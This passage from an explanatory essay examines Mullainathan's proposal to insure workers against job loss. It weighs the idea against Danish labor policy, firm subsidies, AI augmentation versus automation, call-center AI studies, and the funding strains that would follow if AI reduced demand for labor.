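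Under the reform that began in 1994, unemployed people still have a right to income and help, but they must apply for jobs, meet a caseworker, take part in programs and accept suitable work. Officials can cut the benefits of people who refuse, and 12% of the unemployed lost some benefits this way in 2021. Denmark also shortened its unemployment insurance, which now lasts two years, still far longer than in the United States. A low-paid single Dane gets 83% of former take-home pay after three months of unemployment. Even in the third year, when means-tested aid has replaced insurance, that person gets up to 67%, compared with 8% in the United States.

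Unemployment fell after the reform and averaged 4.4% over the 15 years to 2020. Kreiner and Svarer mostly credit *active labor market policy*, meaning training, job-search help and monitoring intended to move unemployed people into work. A national trend cannot prove that, especially since Danish wage bargaining was also changing in the 1990s, so the experiments are more persuasive evidence.

In the winter of 2005–06, two Danish counties gave extra help to newly unemployed people born in the first half of any month. They got early job-search help, frequent meetings and, if they were still out of work after 18 weeks, at least three months in a full-time program. People born later in the month got the usual help. After ten weeks, about half of the first group were still unemployed, compared with about 60% of the second. By about 20 weeks, the first group had 30% fewer people out of work than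 the second. The government's net gain was about $2,500 per person.

Much of this came from a *threat effect*, in which people found work before a compulsory program was due to start. In a later experiment, individual meetings with caseworkers did more for the public finances than early job training or education did. This fits the American finding about personal help and suggests that Mullainathan gave lifelong learning too much credit. The best evidence is for meetings and obligations, although Denmark's government also pays for vocational training for people who have jobs. Meetings and obligations worked less well for people who had been out of work for a long time or were ill.

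The obligations are also hard to reconcile with the "peace of mind" he wanted for workers. A system that pushes people to take a job before a program starts is partly designed to make unemployment less comfortable. He might reasonably accept that in return for two years of good benefits, but it is a different policy from the one he described to American readers.

The Danish model would also have been much more expensive. Denmark spends about 2% of national income on active labor market policy, more than any other rich country, while the United States spends about 0.1%. Kreiner and Svarer calculate that spending 2% would have cost the United States $440 billion in 2022, before paying for any benefits. They also doubt that the model would transfer easily to a larger and more varied country. Danish unions negotiate high minimum wages, and the employment gap between natives and immigrants is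 nearly 30 percentage points in Denmark, compared with less than 20 in the United States.

### Should governments let failing firms close?

Mullainathan's claim that subsidies protect old firms at the expense of new ones is plausible, but subsidies can save jobs. Some of the best evidence comes from a British program that subsidized investment by manufacturers in poorer areas. In a 2019 paper, the economist Chiara Criscuolo and her colleagues used changes in European Union rules on which areas qualified to study the program's effects. They found that raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased an area's manufacturing employment by about 10%. An earlier version of the paper estimated the cost at about $6,300 per job.

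All of the gain came from small firms. Large companies took the money without expanding, and the subsidies did not make firms more productive. These results support Mullainathan's view in his example of a large manufacturer asking for help, but they count against a general rule of letting firms fail. However, the program paid for investment, and aid to a plant that is about to close may do much less good.

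The harder objection is that closures can damage a whole town, and people often do not leave. David Autor and colleagues found in 2025 that places hit by Chinese imports in the 2000s had regained all the jobs they lost by 2019. But the new jobs were often in lower-paid services and went mostly to young people and immigrants. Few of the former factory workers moved into the growing industries, and moving away became less common. Creative destruction eventually renewed these places, as Schumpeter's theory predicts, but the people who had lost their jobs benefited little.

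Mullainathan could reply that this is an argument for better insurance, since insurance should cover the factory workers' losses. That is a good reply as far as the workers are concerned. Insurance pays people wherever they live, so it would also keep some money in local shops while new employers arrive. But it would not replace a town's lost tax revenue or compensate a shopkeeper whose customers have less to spend.

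The reply also depends on the insurance being in place first, but American insurance still covers only a small part of what a displaced worker loses. Until it covers more, a temporary subsidy that keeps a small employer open can be the better policy, even if it delays something new.

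## What does he say about AI and jobs now, and does the case for insurance still hold?

Since 2025 Mullainathan has argued that people can choose what kind of technology AI becomes. In April 2025 he told Justin Lahart of the Wall Street Journal that "automation is just one path" and that nothing about AI rules out the other path, augmentation. He said "we can influence" whether people build tools that replace them or improve them. MIT News reproduces these remarks. His 2017 column had treated technology as an unpredictable force that governments should protect workers from.

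He also told Lahart that the benchmarks developers try to do well on push them toward automation, and that this path will be hard to reverse. Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Most give the AI a task to do alone and compare its result with a correct answer or a professional's work, so systems score better when they need people less. The Remote Labor Index, for example, gives no credit to a tool that makes a freelancer better at the work. His worry about reversal is reasonable, because a company that closes its support department loses the people who know the work and the junior staff who were learning it.

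Résumé screening, one of his examples, shows how the two paths differ. A company can train software on its recruiters' past decisions to sort applicants as they would, only faster, but the software may copy their mistakes. For a 2004 paper, Simison recounts, Mullainathan and the economist Marianne Bertrand sent employers in Chicago and Boston fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Those with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Software trained on such callbacks could learn the same preference. To augment its recruiters, a company would start with what they find hard, such as noticing a strong applicant with an unusual background. It would then build software that points out such applicants and leaves the decision to the recruiter. Both tools might use the same data and similar mathematics.

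### Bicycles for the mind

Mullainathan leads The Bike Shop, an MIT initiative to build algorithms that serve as "bicycles for the mind." Simison traces the image to a 1973 *Scientific American* graphic comparing how efficiently animals move, in which a person on a bicycle easily came first. In one project, Mullainathan, his MIT colleague Ashesh Rambachan and collaborators in India are collecting thousands of examples of students' math homework to map where students get confused, so that teachers can help them.

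Another idea is a tool that shows judges or doctors what they would normally decide in a similar case. A judge in a bad mood could then notice that today's decision is unusual and ask why. In MIT's *The sweet taste of a new idea* (2025), Mullainathan sums this up as "average-you is better than you" and says that automating abilities people already have is "hard to get excited about."

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, say such tools should help people make the choices they would make after carefully considering all the information available. They define a person's error as the difference between that considered choice and the one the person actually makes. Economists who would leave people alone assume that this error is close to zero, while those who favor nudges, such as automatic enrollment in a pension, assume that most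 people err in the same direction. Ludwig and colleagues want algorithms that reduce the error even when it differs from person to person. They admit that measuring the considered choice is an unsolved problem, and suggest checking whether people stick to a choice after seeing new arguments and framings.

This work could also improve the safety net. The paper describes a New York City court form so confusing that 47% of recipients missed their court date. A clearer version reduced missed appearances by 7 percentage points, and the researchers found that a language model could clearly summarize the original in seconds. A similar tool could help the many unemployed Americans who never claim benefits they may be owed.

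Mullainathan's detailed public statements on AI and jobs seem to date from 2025, before the past year's large advances. *Exploring the societal impacts of AI* (Daniel, 2026) links him to MIT's 2026 AI and Society Forum, which covered the present and future workplace.

### Do the two positions conflict?

Steering and insurance mostly complement each other. Someone can doubt every forecast about truck drivers and still believe that developers, funders and employers influence whether new tools replace workers or help them. Steering could reduce job losses, and insurance would pay the people who still lose their jobs.

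Mullainathan still isn't confident that anyone can foresee where the technology is going. In a conversation from December 2023, which Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2025) reissued, he called AI a technology "whose shape we don't really understand." Yet he also said that AI would make everyone better off "for sure," though he added that this would require good governance. His 2017 column is a good argument against such certainty.

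A government that funds augmentation has to choose which tools to support, so it must predict how each tool will affect the people who use it. This is hard to do. In Autor and Thompson's research, similar software had opposite effects on accounting clerks and inventory clerks, in both wages and employment. Insurance requires much less foresight because it pays after the loss.

Ludwig and colleagues also list a person's risk of job loss among the things predictive algorithms forecast well. This is compatible with the 2017 column, though it sounds like a reversal. An algorithm trained on past layoffs can estimate who is most at risk in an ordinary year, but it has no examples of what happens when a new technology changes which jobs are at risk.

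### What happened in call centers?

Call centers, another of his examples, provide some of the best evidence that AI can make workers better at their jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, covers 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. The company gave agents an AI assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet. The assistant read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. It was trained on earlier conversations, including those of the company's best agents.

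Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about twice as much. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

The researchers also studied outages, when the software failed and agents had to work without suggestions. Agents who had used the assistant for long enough still handled chats faster than before they got it, and those who had followed its suggestions most closely kept more of the gain. They seem to have learned from the assistant as well as relied on it. But the outages were short, so they don't show how long the skills would last if the company took the tool away.

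Mullainathan and Raymond both took part in a January 2025 panel on AI and work. getAbstract's *AI and Opportunity* (2025) concludes, among other things, that tools that help people learn can speed up skill development, especially for lower-skilled workers. Ludwig and colleagues describe a trial that gives this some support outside call centers. It tested a training program for Chicago police officers that included a simulator for practicing how to judge ambiguous situations. Among 2,070 officers, the training reduced the use of non-lethal force by 23%. The simulator was only part of the course, so the trial cannot isolate its effect.

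A tool can help every worker who uses it and still reduce the number of workers. If support agents resolve 15% more problems per hour, a company with a fixed number of problems needs about 13% fewer hours of work. Companies will keep as many agents only if cheaper support leads them to provide more of it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied agents within one company, so their results can't show what happens to employment across the industry.

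The call-center study therefore supports Mullainathan's claim that AI can augment workers, but it does not show that augmentation will protect their jobs. Rinehart (2026) similarly told Congress that, in the wider research, the workers AI is most likely to replace are often not the ones who benefit from using it.

### Can anyone steer a technology?

An obvious objection to the 2025 position is that nobody knows how to steer innovation. A better language model improves both the assistant that helps a support agent and the chatbot that replaces one. Competition also makes restraint difficult. In 2023, Mullainathan himself described AI development as "a free-for-all," in which good behavior by OpenAI would not stop anyone else. And employers choose many of the tools, often to save on wages.

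He could reply that developers already steer AI whenever they decide what to measure. They could create a benchmark that rewards augmentation without predicting the future of call centers. Testers could give people the same work with and without a tool, score the difference, and then take the tool away to see what they had learned. This would cost more than automated grading, but governments and foundations could pay for it.

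They would still have to decide what counts as helping workers. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson describe pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable," in a February 2026 paper quoted in Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026). The call-center assistant only partly meets that standard. It made beginners more productive, but it also narrowed the gap between them and the veterans, whose experience may now be worth less to employers. Higher productivity can also come with more inequality. Computers contributed to both, according to Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025). Their paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, finds mixed evidence on whether AI increases or reduces inequality.

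Liability law is another way to influence what companies do with AI. In the 2023 conversation Mullainathan suggested making whoever uses an algorithm responsible for what it does, so that a hospital would answer for a chatbot's bad advice as it would for a nurse's. The economist Luigi Zingales, who co-hosts the podcast, later said that a trucking company facing such liability would probably hesitate to replace its drivers. The rule would slow automation where mistakes are expensive, though it could also discourage useful tools that leave people in charge. Zingales told Mullainathan that liability rules would do little to direct the technology's future. Mullainathan answered that society needs "some experiments in governance."

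This reply shows that people can influence AI, but it gives much less reason to think they can do so precisely enough to protect particular workers. Workers would therefore still need insurance even if people succeeded in steering AI.

### What if there are too few jobs to move to?

The 2017 proposal is meant to help people move between jobs, so it depends on there being other jobs to move to. It also depends on most people earning wages at any given time, because taxes on wages provide most of the funding for American unemployment insurance and Social Security. If AI reduced the demand for labor as a whole, both conditions could fail.

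Suppose an economy has 100 workers who each earn $50,000, and a tax on wages funds a $25,000 benefit for anyone without a job. If technology keeps closing some occupations while others grow, many people may lose a job at some point, but only a few are out of work at once. With five people out of work, the benefits cost $125,000. The other 95 together earn $4.75 million, so a tax of about 2.6% covers the benefits.

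A fall in the demand for labor as a whole leaves more people out of work and fewer people paying for them. It can also reduce the wages of those who still have jobs. These invented figures show how quickly the tax rises if benefits stay the same:

| People without work | Wage of those still working | Tax on wages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $50,000 | 2.6% |
| 10 | $50,000 | 5.6% |
| 25 | $50,000 | 16.7% |
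| 25 | $40,000 | 20.8% |
| 50 | $40,000 | 62.5% |

With half the workforce unemployed and wages down by a fifth, people with jobs would keep $15,000 after the tax, less than the $25,000 that people without jobs receive. The system would collapse long before reaching that point. Even a much smaller tax increase would make hiring a person more expensive compared with buying software, which could reduce employment further. Social Security would depend on the same shrinking source of revenue, so retired people would be hurt too, even though AI never threatened their jobs.

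Changing who pays could keep the benefits affordable. If AI produces more goods and services with fewer workers, the economy gets richer while a larger share of its income goes to the owners of companies and machines. A government could then fund benefits by taxing profits, other capital income, or consumption. Companies can move profits abroad, though, and consumption taxes also fall on people without jobs. But Mullainathan's warning against betting on one forecast applies to taxes as well as to training. If nobody knows how much of the country's income will come from work, a mixture of taxes would raise money more reliably than a wage tax.

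Funding alone would not solve the problem. Temporary benefits are designed for job searches that end, retraining helps only if employers want the new skills, and wage insurance pays only people who find work. If a large share of the population could not find jobs at any reasonable wage, support would have to last indefinitely and would start to resemble a basic income.

Economists disagree about how likely this is. In February 2026 the New York Times published "What if Labor Becomes Unnecessary?", a discussion among Autor, Anton Korinek, who studies the economics of advanced AI, and Natasha Sarin, a Yale law professor and former Treasury official (MIT, *NYT Opinion*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment says people in the wider debate are divided over how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strongly the economy will create new jobs. It puts Korinek among the "alarmed," who expect rapid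 progress in AI but doubt that new jobs will appear fast enough, and Autor, with an asterisk, among the "excited."

History supports those who expect new jobs to replace the old ones. Machines took over nearly all the farm work that once employed most Americans, yet real income per worker is now about 25 times what it was in the late 18th century, and workers still receive about two-thirds of national income, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*. But farming is a weaker precedent for AI than it seems, because a tractor could not do the factory and office jobs that replaced farm work, while AI may be able to do many of the new jobs as soon as they appear.

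### What do the American data show so far?

There is not yet evidence of a general fall in demand for labor in the United States. Companies increasingly cite AI as a reason for layoffs, but the Stanford policy institute SIEPR reports that both industry leaders and labor economists are skeptical of this explanation. AI may explain some narrow layoffs. Others seem intended to free up cash for investment in AI or to reverse overhiring during the pandemic.

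Young people in jobs exposed to AI seem to be doing worst. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, after accounting for changes that affected a whole firm. They used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI automates work rather than augmenting it, as Mullainathan's distinction would predict. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers reported that the gap had widened to 19% but that there was still no widespread displacement, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

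Other researchers read the evidence differently. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cites a study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag in which unemployment rose less in occupations more exposed to AI. That study used a public survey much smaller than the ADP data, so it provides little evidence about narrow age groups. Another study in the same review found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so something else must have started the fall, even if AI later added to it.

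So far, AI seems to be concentrating losses on some workers rather than ending work, so the case for insurance still holds. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that such uneven effects call for targeted, adaptive policy rather than sweeping intervention. Insurance is already targeted in one sense, because it pays the people who turn out to have lost.

But American insurance mostly pays out when someone is laid off, and according to SIEPR, human resource executives see AI's effect more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. A graduate who cannot find a first job usually has too little past pay to qualify for unemployment insurance, and wage insurance wouldn't help because there is no old wage to compare with a new one. Covering that graduate would take a policy Mullainathan did not propose in 2017, such as a flat allowance for new job seekers or a subsidy for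 employers who hire and train them.
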